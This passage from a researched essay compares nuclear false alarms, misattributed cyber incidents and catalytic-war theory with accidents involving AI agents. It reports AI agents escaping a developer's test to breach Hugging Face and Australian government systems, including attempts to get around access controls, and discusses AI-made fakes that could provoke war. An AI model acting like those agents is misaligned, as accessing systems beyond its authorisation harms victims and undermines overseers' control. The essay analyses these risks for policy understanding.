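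The 1995 rocket was launched to study the northern lights, but to Russian radar crews it looked like a submarine missile that could blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the warning did not reach the crews, a weakness that later notification agreements tried to fix. Forden writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale nuclear attack. However, he also infers with fair confidence, from what Russian satellites could see at the time, that Yeltsin's display showed no attack, so it is hard to say how close Russia came.

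### What stopped the mistakes from spreading

The most useful protection was a second source of evidence that could not share the first one's fault. Hart and Goldwater call the American design "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor and radars detect the missile itself, so a single fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. In June 1980 the bomber command received data on submarine missiles directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD, and only the NORAD line showed an attack. The missile's trajectory served as a second source at Przewodów, as did the utility's logs in Illinois, although phoning Mimlitz would have been quicker. In 1898 the closest equivalent was Spain's offer of a joint inquiry, which the American court turned down. Petrov had no second source he could rely on in the minutes available. The Soviet Union apparently launched new satellites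 later to see the American missile fields from another angle.

Set procedures helped commanders make good use of the little time they had. NORAD and the other command posts could hold three kinds of conference, each more serious than the last, and only the third included the president. Crews could also take steps such as starting bombers' engines, which improved the bombers' chance of escaping a real attack, and switch the engines off again if the alarm was false.

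Such precautions carried their own risk, because the other side might see them. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers could mistake an American alert for preparation for an attack and raise their own alert level. An anonymous official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied almost three weeks later, calling parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

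Political context probably matters less than people tend to assume. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism in 1979 to low tension between the superpowers, though the National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult. By June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and officers still dismissed the alarm within minutes because the data were so plainly wrong. Petrov dismissed his alarm in 1983, one of the worst years of the Cold War. A secret American review later concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger" that year, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Context seems to have mattered more when the evidence was weak and there was plenty of time, as in 1898 and 1998,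 when Americans suspected a country the United States was already quarrelling with.

In all eight cases, somebody doubted the alarm or accusation, or was at least in a position to. The cases differed in whether that person had a part in the decision. Petrov was the officer whose report counted, and the bomber command's duty staff used their direct line to NORAD. Sigsbee and Alger could only offer opinions, and Mimlitz did not know that anyone was asking.

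Doubting alarms can also be a mistake, because a command that learns to dismiss them may eventually dismiss a true one. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were false, and wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack if stray signals had come first. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

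### Would someone catch the next one?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that systems like NORAD's will keep producing dangerous failures however hard their operators try. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a system with many interacting parts, small faults combine in ways the designers did not foresee. If the parts are also tightly connected, a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, since every device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

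The false alarms of 1980 fit the theory well. A faulty chip caused the first by corrupting a message meant to test the communication lines. On 6 June, NORAD set off a second false alarm while trying to reproduce the first, and some bomber crews started their engines again.

Sagan also doubts that organisations learn much from such events, because their leaders would rather blame a cheap chip or a careless technician than their own design. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for its tests, but the request failed for lack of money. In March 1980 NORAD's commander wrote that "stringent safeguards" now prevented a repeat. Three more false alerts followed in May and June. They had a different cause, so the commander was technically right, but further false alerts are roughly what Sagan would have predicted.

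Officials replied that people had caught every error. Brown told Carter that the warning system corrected mistakes before they could spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war. Their figures partly support this. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about odd signals and changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four events went to the second level, where senior officers join, and no event then or earlier reached the third.

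Government auditors were more concerned than the senators. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report to Congress, stated that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and four years later a GAO witness told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The auditors and the senators may have been assessing different things, since a bomber force can react too early even when no one is about to fire a nuclear weapon.

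The two camps largely agree that false alarms will recur. Brown himself warned Carter that some unrelated malfunction might one day cause another, and in June 1980 he called the situation "very serious". The main disagreement is over whether people would catch the next false alarm in worse conditions. Sagan asks what would have happened if a false display had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Overlap with a missile test is plausible. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in an exercise. Sensors detected them, and one seemed at first to be on a course that could reach the United States. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, worried that American war plans of the late 1970s had come to include the option of launching while an attack was still on its way, which left less time to confirm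 that the attack was real.

The fact that no alarm led to war barely helps distinguish a fairly safe system from a very dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that every serious false alarm has a one-in-ten chance of ending in a nuclear launch. The chance of getting through four of them without a launch is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If each alarm has a one-in-a-hundred chance instead, it is about 96%. Getting through four alarms without a launch is therefore the likely outcome in both cases.

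Defenders of the system can answer that all 147 possible threats should count as tests, not just four. In that case, a failure rate of one in ten can be ruled out, because the chance of getting through all 147 without a failure would be about one in five million. But most of the 147 were presumably easy to dismiss, and success with easy cases is weak evidence of success with hard ones, so neither count is obviously right.

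There is also a selection problem, because researchers can only examine the cases that the world survived. If one of the alarms had led to a full nuclear exchange, many of the people who might have studied it would be dead and the documents gone. A clean record would therefore be likely even if the danger had been large. The absence of nuclear war is still some evidence that the danger was small, since a war in 1979 would have left survivors who knew about it, but it is weaker evidence than a clean record usually provides.

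Wrong accusations that nobody ever corrected are missing from the record, so the correction times of one day, 13 days and three weeks are probably shorter than is typical. The cause of the *Maine* explosion is still in dispute.

Minor alarms are missing too. NORAD staff told the senators that equipment faults produced false messages perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

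Even accounts of the famous cases may be unreliable. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken by a call at three in the morning on 9 November 1979, heard that 2,200 missiles were coming, and was a minute from calling the president when the alarm ended. Forden, however, puts the 1979 alarm shortly before nine in the morning. Another alarm began at 2.26am in June 1980, and a count of 2,200 would fit that one, because it came from a chip that was filling in 2s. Brzezinski may have merged the two alarms in his memory, and notes by his aide William Odom, published in 2020, have raised doubts about whether Brzezinski ever received the call.

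### What does not carry over to AI accidents

If screens show missiles half an hour away and nothing lands, everybody knows within the hour that the alarm was false. Waiting doesn't settle an AI accident in the same way, because the files really have been stolen and a second sensor would only confirm the intrusion. The victim's government has to work out whether anybody intended it, which radar and satellite operators never had to do. The nearest equivalent to a second sensor for checking intent is the developer's own logs, which that government does not control.

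The *Maine* explosion and the Solar Sunrise intrusions resemble an AI accident more closely than Petrov's false alarm does, because both involved real damage or a real intrusion that investigators had to explain. Investigators had days or weeks to do so, as they would after most AI accidents. A month gives a government time to make hundreds of phone calls, but leaks and speeches during that month can also commit it to the wrong answer.

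Oddness is also a somewhat less useful clue when the suspected attack is espionage. Officers in 1980 could dismiss a display on which the number of missiles changed erratically, because no real attack would look like that. Petrov could dismiss a warning of five missiles for much the same reason. But spies often break into strange places and take small things, so a single intruder searching a statistics portal is quite consistent with ordinary espionage.

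NORAD's staff also had experience with false alarms that nobody yet has with AI accidents. They handled odd signals several times a day, and nearly all were harmless, so it was natural to assume at first that a new one was probably harmless too. An analyst who has studied a hundred state operations and two escaped AI agents will probably suspect a state first. That may change if AI accidents become common enough, but Shulman's worry about complacency would then apply.

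The largest difference may be in how much harm a mistake could do. Petrov and the officers at NORAD knew that wrongly confirming an attack could help start a nuclear war, so they had strong reason to check again. A minister deciding whether to expel a few diplomats over a hacked portal risks much less. Ministers are therefore likely to act on weaker evidence, and wrong accusations over AI accidents should be more frequent than mistaken nuclear launches, though each would do far less damage at first.

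## Who gains from blaming foreign hackers?

The first people to describe an intrusion in public are often the people whose job was to prevent it. A company that lost its customers' data looks less careless if the thief was a foreign intelligence service, and an official whose system failed would rather the cause be an attack than poor preparation. Even people who aren't lying tend to settle on the explanation that suits them when the evidence is thin, and a government may then act on it.

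### Yahoo's state-sponsored thieves

In September 2016 the internet company Yahoo announced that hackers had stolen data from at least 500 million accounts in late 2014. Yahoo said it believed the thief was a "state-sponsored actor" but did not name the state. The announcement came at an awkward time for Yahoo because the telecoms company Verizon was about to buy its main business. InfoArmor, a security firm, soon disputed this account, saying the thieves were professional criminals, although it thought one of their customers had links to a state.

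Yahoo was largely right. In March 2017 the US Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two criminal hackers who had allegedly worked with them. According to the indictment, one of the hackers also used his access to look for gift card and credit card numbers, so InfoArmor was partly right too. The FSB officers have never appeared in an American court, so no judge or jury has tested the case against them.

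Yahoo misled people by staying silent about a data breach. The SEC, the American financial regulator, found that Yahoo's security team knew within days of the intrusion that Russian hackers had taken what the team called the company's "crown jewels". According to SEC Actions' *SEC Penalizes Yahoo $35 Million For Massive, Undisclosed Cyber Theft*, the team had established by December 2014 that the hackers had the data of at least 108 million users and had got into 26 accounts connected to Russia. Senior managers and company lawyers were told about the breach, but for 21 months Yahoo's reports to investors described data breaches only as a possibility. In 2018 the company paid a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

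Marissa Mayer, Yahoo's former chief executive, told Congress in November 2017 that "even robust defenses" were not enough against a state-sponsored attack, according to an article on the website of Jim Langevin, then a congressman. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain the 21 months, and even an accurate attribution can serve as an excuse.

Yahoo's shares fell by about 3% after the announcement, and Verizon cut its purchase price by $350 million, or 7.25%, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2018). Nobody knows whether investors would have reacted more harshly if Yahoo had blamed ordinary criminals, so it is hard to say how much the excuse helped.

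### Officials whose systems failed

On 7 May 2017 the comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to write to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, to object to its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The FCC's online comment system became unavailable. The next day the agency's chief information officer, David Bray, blamed distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a website with requests until it stops working. He said "external actors" had done this deliberately but did not accuse a country.

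In August 2018 the FCC's inspector general rejected the claim. The likely causes of the disruption were faults in the system's design and a rush of viewers following Oliver's links. Investigators looked for signs of coordination, such as identical requests, and found none, according to PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*. The FBI also told them it had no intelligence suggesting an attack. Techdirt's *Ajit Pai Throws His Employees Under The Bus* reported that the investigators found no evidence that FCC staff or contractors had analysed the server logs.

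Blaming an attack suited the agency in two ways. It drew attention away from the website's bad design, and it let the agency deny that a wave of public opposition to the repeal had brought the site down. The inspector general wrote that some managers and staff had told the chairman's office the event was a crime, when the apparent cause was the system's own shortcomings. The chairman, Ajit Pai, then blamed Bray, whom the previous administration had hired. Free Press, a group that campaigned for the rules, held Pai's office responsible in its statement *FCC Inspector General Report Shows Chairman Pai’s Office Misled the Public* (2018).

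The inspector general found that the FCC later misrepresented facts to Congress, including what the FBI had advised. Investigators suspected three officials of lying to Congress, according to Gizmodo, but prosecutors declined to take the case. There is less evidence that anyone knew on 8 May that the claim of an attack was false. Techdirt wrote that the FCC "made up" the attack, which goes further than the finding about the logs. Someone who has not looked at the logs can sincerely believe there was an attack, perhaps more easily than someone who has.

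The report of a break-in at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, may have been a more innocent mistake. On 5 February 2021 an employee saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, rise from 100 to 11,000 parts per million, and changed it back. Three days later the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, told a press conference that someone had broken in and that "it's a bad actor". ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) reported that he did not know whether the intruder was in the United States or abroad. The security expert Bruce Schneier guessed that it was a disgruntled insider. His *Attack against Florida Water Treatment Facility* (2021) noted that the incident resembled a Russian attack on Ukraine's power supply, but that Russia had no sensible reason to attack the plant.

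Two years later Al Braithwaite, who had been Oldsmar's city manager and stood beside the sheriff at the press conference, called the incident a "non-event" that was over in two minutes. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reported that an employee had clicked on the wrong buttons. Braithwaite said the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and thought the employee who caught the change had probably made it himself.

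CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports a more limited statement by the FBI, which told the outlet that it "was not able to confirm" a targeted intrusion. An information-sharing centre for water utilities had suggested human error early on. An employee who meant to type 110 but left two old zeros behind would have changed the setting to 11,000. No outside evidence has overturned this explanation, but the sheriff's office still described the case as open in 2023.

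Nobody in Oldsmar is known to have lied, but the story made nearly everyone involved look good. The mayor told the city council that the incident was "a success story", and a councillor praised his television appearance, according to ProPublica. In Washington, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency cited Oldsmar in support of a $1 billion grant programme, and an environmental official mentioned it when announcing new rules for water utilities. Many small utilities are badly protected, so these officials had a reasonable case without Oldsmar, but none of them had much reason to ask whether the hack had happened.

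The threat of punishment might have made the FCC's staff more careful with Congress, but it would not have helped in Oldsmar, where people apparently believed what they said. Asking whether anyone had checked the logs before the press conference would have helped in both cases.

### Reasons to blame someone else, or nobody

When a foreign state is blamed for an attack, the victim can lose a large insurance payout, because property policies have long excluded damage from war. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and crippled computers at the drug company Merck, the food company Mondelez and many other organizations. In February 2018, the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Insurers cited the war exclusion in refusing to pay Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion, and Mondelez, which claimed more than $100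 million.

Merck sued in New Jersey and won. An appeals court held in May 2023 that the exclusion required military action, and that NotPetya's spread through commercial accounting software did not qualify, whoever was behind it. Merck settled with its remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. Mondelez had settled with its insurer, Zurich, in October 2022 on undisclosed terms.

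By then the insurance market Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to write clearer exclusions. Stand-alone cyber policies that started or renewed from 31 March 2023 had to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. They also had to set out how insurer and customer would decide whether a state was responsible. Under model clauses that the Lloyd's Market Association published in 2021, the main test was whether the government of the country where the damaged computers were located had blamed another state. Until it did, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible.

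A theft like the one at Yahoo would fall well short of that threshold, so a company can often still say "state-sponsored" without losing its insurance coverage. An AI accident that shut down a power grid might reach it. The victims would then want to show that no state was involved, while their insurers would save money if one was. The victims might also prefer the accident explanation because suing a rich AI company is easier than collecting damages from a foreign intelligence service. A government that blamed a foreign state could cost its own companies a lot of money, and they would probably warn it about this.

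The law gives companies a weaker reason to be careful about blaming a state. Yahoo paid a penalty for keeping quiet about a breach, not for its attribution, which was sound. In October 2024 the SEC fined the communications company Avaya $1 million for playing down an intrusion, partly because Avaya had left out the likely involvement of a state. An American company with shareholders can therefore get into trouble for omitting a state's likely role as well as for making one up.

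Many victims would rather say nothing, which avoids both the insurance dispute and the false statement. Victims who stay silent do little to cause a misattribution, since they accuse nobody. Silence from an AI developer is more dangerous because it keeps the developer's logs out of the investigation.

### How OpenAI behaved

OpenAI did not blame foreign hackers for the Hugging Face intrusion or the Australian one. In July it could perhaps have blamed them for a while by suggesting that an outsider had passed through its network, but it admitted responsibility the day after it found the link.

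By that point OpenAI would have found it hard to keep quiet. Hugging Face had already gone public and found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was also forgiving, saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Even a purely calculating company would have come forward in this position, as an honest one would.

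OpenAI's announcement was accurate on the main point but flattering to the company. OpenAI presented the incident in the title as two companies working together, wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited defenders to apply for access to its models. It also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face only with Hugging Face's help, and readers could not have told this from the announcement.

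Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for a fuller account. In its later technical report, OpenAI disclosed that on 27 June, almost two weeks before the intrusion, its staff had traced suspicious scanning of its internal network to the ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The July announcement looks incomplete rather than dishonest, since OpenAI had described its findings as preliminary and later published the damaging details itself.

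At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI took at least 29 days to send that email, compared with one day in July, and did not tell the public before the prime minister did.

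Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He told the hearing it had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

The wait did not produce a reliable account. According to documents described by Information Age, OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Its apology 18 days later, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Nothing public shows that OpenAI knew this when it sent the email, and findings often change during an investigation. But if four weeks of checking left an error of this kind, the company might as well have written in August and corrected itself later.

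OpenAI also decided that its agents' activity at a fourth agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, did not meet its criterion for disclosure. The company said the activity "seemed consistent with public access" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). But in the apology that Gibson reproduces, OpenAI says the agents had also tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls. A failed break-in exposes no data, but it can leave traces in the victim's logs, and an investigator who finds unexplained traces might suspect that a foreign intelligence service was looking for a way in.

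The difference between one day and 29 fits the cynical theory that companies confess quickly only when they are about to be found out. It also fits the more ordinary explanation that the Hugging Face intrusion was a week old and in the news, whereas the Australian one was two months old and turned up in a retrospective review. We can't tell which explanation is right from two cases at one company. The strongest evidence against the cynical one is that OpenAI wrote to Australia at all. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day on the review.

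Its rival Anthropic told the same hearing that it would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had not found any such case in Australia, so this claim was untested. In July it had revealed that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it did not name publicly.

Australian officials had interests to protect. The documents show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese's complaint about the company's delay was fair, but it drew attention away from an agency that had failed to notice the intrusion. If OpenAI had stayed silent and someone in Canberra had found the traces a year later, officials would have been much more comfortable blaming a sophisticated foreign spy than a research agent looking up the cost of skin medicines.

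## Could a third party use the confusion to start a war?

Yahoo and the FCC at most wanted an excuse for their own failures. A third party might want the damaged government to retaliate against the wrong country. Cold War strategists used the term *catalytic war* for a war between two states that a third party sets off. The third party hopes to come through unharmed, like a catalyst in a chemical reaction.

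### Herman Kahn's least likely war

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1960), in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, listed five ways a nuclear war might start, roughly in order of probability, and put catalytic war, in which a third party provokes a war between two others, last. In the usual version, a country ranked third, fourth or fifth in power gets the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places. Kahn found this implausible. He could hardly imagine a government deciding to take such great risks, and he thought the United States and the Soviet Union would probably build slow-reacting forces "with a lot of stops in them".

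Kahn worried more about a desperate country that could solve its problem only through a bigger war. For example, if India were losing a war against China, it might use any available method to make the Americans strike China and Russia. Kahn also suggested a wider definition that would cover any country dragging larger ones into its quarrel, under which he counted the First World War. But the great powers knew whom they were fighting in 1914. An AI accident raises the narrower danger of retaliation against the wrong country.

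In *Some Problems in the Near Future* (1962), Kahn imagined a country that loses two cities to missiles from submarines and cannot tell whose submarines they were. He noted that a third power could attack at less risk to itself if there were an obvious suspect.

In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), bombs from Egypt fall on Washington and the Americans retaliate against Russia. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), thought such novels were more explicit about how this could happen than anything analysts had published. He argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." In his view, a false alarm or a third party's mischief is dangerous when leaders believe that striking first would give either side a large advantage. If they lose nothing by waiting an hour, they can use the hour to find out what happened. Schelling therefore thought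 that forces able to survive a surprise attack could calm both sides, since their owner could wait and the other side would know this.

Taken together, these arguments suggest that a provoker needs four conditions:

- **Two rivals that already expect an attack from each other.** Kahn warned, in a passage that Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, reprints, that if both sides are vulnerable to a first strike, even a minor crisis or accident may touch off a war.
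- **A credible imitation.** The damage has to look like the work of one of the rivals.
- **Little time.** The victim must believe that waiting is more dangerous than acting.
- **No trusted way to deny it.** Schelling wanted each side to be able to show the other, after an accident or possible mischief, that it was not preparing to attack.

An AI accident may resemble a hostile state's attack without anyone intending it to. It is much less likely to create time pressure, since stolen files rarely force a minister to decide within the hour. An agent that disabled a warning system during a crisis could create that pressure. On 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a key electronic system failed at the North American air defence command. For four minutes it seemed that the United States might be under nuclear attack, and crews rushed bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs onto runways around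 the world, according to a newspaper report quoted in Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War*. Kahn's "stops" held, in part because General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, suspected a signal failure and did not alert the president. A saboteur who disabled the same system might have caused the same alert.

Political scientists now also use "catalytic" for a way of using nuclear weapons to get help. *Posturing for Peace?* (Narang, 2010) contrasts three nuclear postures open to regional powers. A catalytic posture is designed to make a powerful patron intervene, according to a review of Narang's later book (Arms Control Wonk, 2015). South Africa, Israel and Pakistan all began with one, and Pakistan abandoned it in 1998. President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament in 1993 that the plan had been to reveal the weapons confidentially to a major power such as the United States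 if the situation in the region became serious enough. A state with this posture has no reason to hide its identity, because the patron has to know which state wants help.

### Forged clues at the Winter Olympics

No hackers are known to have started a war by framing another country, but hackers have shown that they can forge the evidence. In February 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. SBS's *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* reported that it took the Games' website offline, stopped some people from printing their tickets and knocked out reporters' Wi-Fi. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reported that it also hit a French IT supplier, two hotels and a software company serving ski resorts.

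*Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a legal guide from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre, reports that within days research teams had found features they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea. North Korea was an easy suspect for an attack on an event in South Korea, and the part of the program that erased files resembled earlier work by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

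A more specific clue was the *Rich header*, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a finished program. It lists the tools, and their versions, that produced the program's parts. Olympic Destroyer had exactly the same header as an older Lazarus program. According to SecurityWeek, the Russian security firm Kaspersky found this header in no other file in its database.

Kaspersky's analysts then compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe and found that somebody had pasted in the Lazarus header (*The devil's in the Rich header*). The header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Microsoft file that did not exist then, and it started up with a routine that only the 2010 version of the tools produces. Building the same code with the 2010 tools gives a completely different header.

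They also found a second copy of the program, which someone had uploaded to a virus-scanning service from France on the day of the attack. Its timestamp suggested that the attackers had built it less than two hours after striking the hotels. Its header looked genuine, apparently because the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to forge it.

Some analysts were suspicious for simpler reasons. In Recorded Future's *False Flags From Olympic Destroyer*, a member of the firm's team recalled that finding Chinese code alongside the North Korean code quickly persuaded their lead analyst that somebody was planting clues. North Korea's motive was also doubtful, since its athletes had been invited to the Games. Kaspersky noticed the matching headers on 13 February, but thought the match too good to be true and held off attributing the attack to any group. It announced the forgery on 8 March.

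"Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible," said Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher, according to The Japan Times' *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat* (2018). That was an overstatement, because in October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks. Russia had a plausible motive, since a doping scandal had led to a ban on its team. But the public answer took 32 months, and even the first step, ruling out Lazarus as the source of the header, took Kaspersky more than three weeks with access to a server at one of the hotels.

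The forgers were presumably trying to hide, so it did not matter much to them if the clues pointed in several directions. A third party trying to start a war would need all the clues to point to one country. That is harder to arrange, but if it succeeded, analysts would have fewer contradictions to notice.

### Would AI make it easier?

James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, thinks AI has made catalytic war, in which a third party provokes a war between two nuclear powers, more plausible. In *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), he argues that a provoker can now start such a war by manipulating what the two powers believe about each other. He acknowledges that many people considered the idea unworkable, but they were mostly imagining a provoker with nuclear weapons.

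*Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a summary written for the Modern War Institute, describes three changes that reinforce one another. Commanders receive more data than they can check. Armed forces are automating more of the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces, and operators may trust those systems too much. AI also makes convincing fakes cheap to produce.

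In one of his scenarios, a provoker floods social media with false satellite images of one country's mobile missile launchers on the move, and its rival strikes first. In another, hackers make a fake video of generals plotting an attack and plant it where the other side's intelligence software will collect it. He also describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which the provoker attacks both countries and each believes the other did it. Even an honest exchange might then go badly, because each government would be denying one attack while complaining of another.

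Johnson presents these scenarios as invented. His best real example is from 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry then said that the story was false, and the matter ended there. An aide could have caught the fake quickly, because it quoted an Israeli defence minister who had left office months earlier. The episode shows that a crude fake can draw a nuclear threat from a minister, but Asif's tweet was still far from an order to launch.

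Johnson conceded that an attack on nuclear warning systems would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expected AI to lower the barrier. Since he wrote, AI agents have become able to break into well-defended companies by themselves, which supports his prediction.

Kahn's doubt about the provoker's own risk is still partly justified. In 1954 Israeli military intelligence had a network of Egyptian Jews plant firebombs at American libraries and other targets in Egypt. It hoped Egyptians would be blamed and Britain would keep its troops at the Suez Canal. One device caught fire in an agent's pocket outside a cinema, the police arrested the network, and Israel's defence minister eventually lost his job over the affair. But historians know only about the plots that failed. Hacking is also safer for the provoker than firebombs or submarines. Russia denied responsibility for Olympic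 Destroyer, and the United States was unlikely to arrest the officers it charged.

Other sceptics think governments would not be rushed into war. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that rivals in a crisis often find ways to back down. An Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers in January 2024, and Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel that April. Neither led to full-scale war at the time, though the United States and Israel did go to war with Iran in February 2026. These examples don't test Johnson's argument well, because the United States and Israel knew whom to blame for the attacks.

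A chapter in a Hoover Institution book on defending Taiwan calls accidental war "mythic" and asserts that there is no such thing as an unintentional war. Schelling would have partly agreed, since he thought that every war requires a decision. But a third party trying to provoke a war wants leaders to make that decision deliberately, based on false information. Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) classifies this kind of provocation, called catalytic escalation, as unintentional, which is true for the two countries that end up fighting but not for the third party that tricked them.

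### With a provoker and without one

A third party could fake an attack or exploit a real AI accident. A government could also mistake an accident for an attack without a third party's involvement.

| | Faked attack | Exploited accident | Accident alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the moment | The provoker | The provoker, within limits | Nobody |
| What is false | The evidence of who did it | The claim that a state ordered it | The victim's own inference |
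| What would clear the accused | Proof of forgery | The developer's logs | The developer's logs |
| Could fear of punishment prevent it? | Partly | Partly | Not by deterring an attacker, since there isn't one |

Exploiting an accident takes the least skill. Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test and gets into a power company in a rival country. A third government learns of this and leaks a forged memo in which the developer's government orders the intrusion. The third government doesn't have to hack anything, and the technical evidence will seem to support the memo because investigators will find a real intruder that came from the accused country.

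But the provoker has to act before the developer explains what happened, and cannot know whether that will take days, as it did with Hugging Face, or months, as in Australia. Once the developer opens its logs, governments can compare the forged memo with a detailed record of an agent that nobody sent, although a hostile government may not believe the record.

Kahn had already considered an accident that no third party provoked. In his example, an American submarine fires missiles at the United States by mistake. The Soviet Union sees the explosions and may decide waiting is too dangerous, because it doubts the Americans will stop to find out who fired. The Americans know it was an accident, but they may fear a Soviet strike and be tempted to attack first. Kahn's remedy was to improve communication and "make waiting safe".

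After the Australian breach, Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that it raised the prospect of hostile acts by AI systems "without a political decision behind them". Such accidents happen at random, usually at quiet moments, whereas a third party trying to start a war can wait for a crisis and stage another incident if the first has no effect.

Accidents may still be the larger danger because there are more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is one faked attack, with a 1% chance of provoking retaliation against an innocent state, and 200 AI accidents that cross a border, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing the same. The chance that at least one accident leads to such retaliation is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2% a year, twice the risk from the faked attack. If the chance per accident is 1 in 100,000, the total falls to about 0.2%, and the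 faked attack is the larger risk. Two hundred accidents is plausible, since OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by October, but nobody has a good estimate of the other numbers.

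## Why do American and Chinese accusations matter?

The United States and China have accused each other of hacking for years, and each rejects or ignores most of what the other alleges. If an AI agent from one country got into a sensitive network in the other, officials there would already have a hostile explanation and little reason to believe a denial.

These are the main accusations since 2024. The NSA is the National Security Agency, which runs America's electronic spying.

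| Date | Accuser | Claim | Evidence published | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | US and allied agencies | Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, got into American infrastructure | The group's techniques, with advice on finding it | Criminals did it, or Americans invented it |
| November 2024 | US agencies | Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, breached telecoms companies | Little at first, technical details in August 2025 | Denial |
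| April 2025 | Harbin police | The NSA attacked the Asian Winter Games | Names of three alleged agents | No admission |
| October 2025 | China's Ministry of State Security | The NSA infiltrated the national time service | A technical report on the alleged tools | No admission |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | A Chinese state group used its AI for spying | A description of the attack, but not of how Anthropic identified the group | An accusation without evidence |
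| August 2026 | US Justice Department | A Chinese contractor's hackers, QTFY, targeted federal bodies | An affidavit and a technical advisory | Disinformation |
| October 2026 | US Justice Department | A second contractor's tools helped hackers get into infrastructure | Court documents | Double standards |
| November 2026 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | China will probably use AI routinely for hacking by 2028 | A forecast | Speculation |

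### Spying and preparing for war

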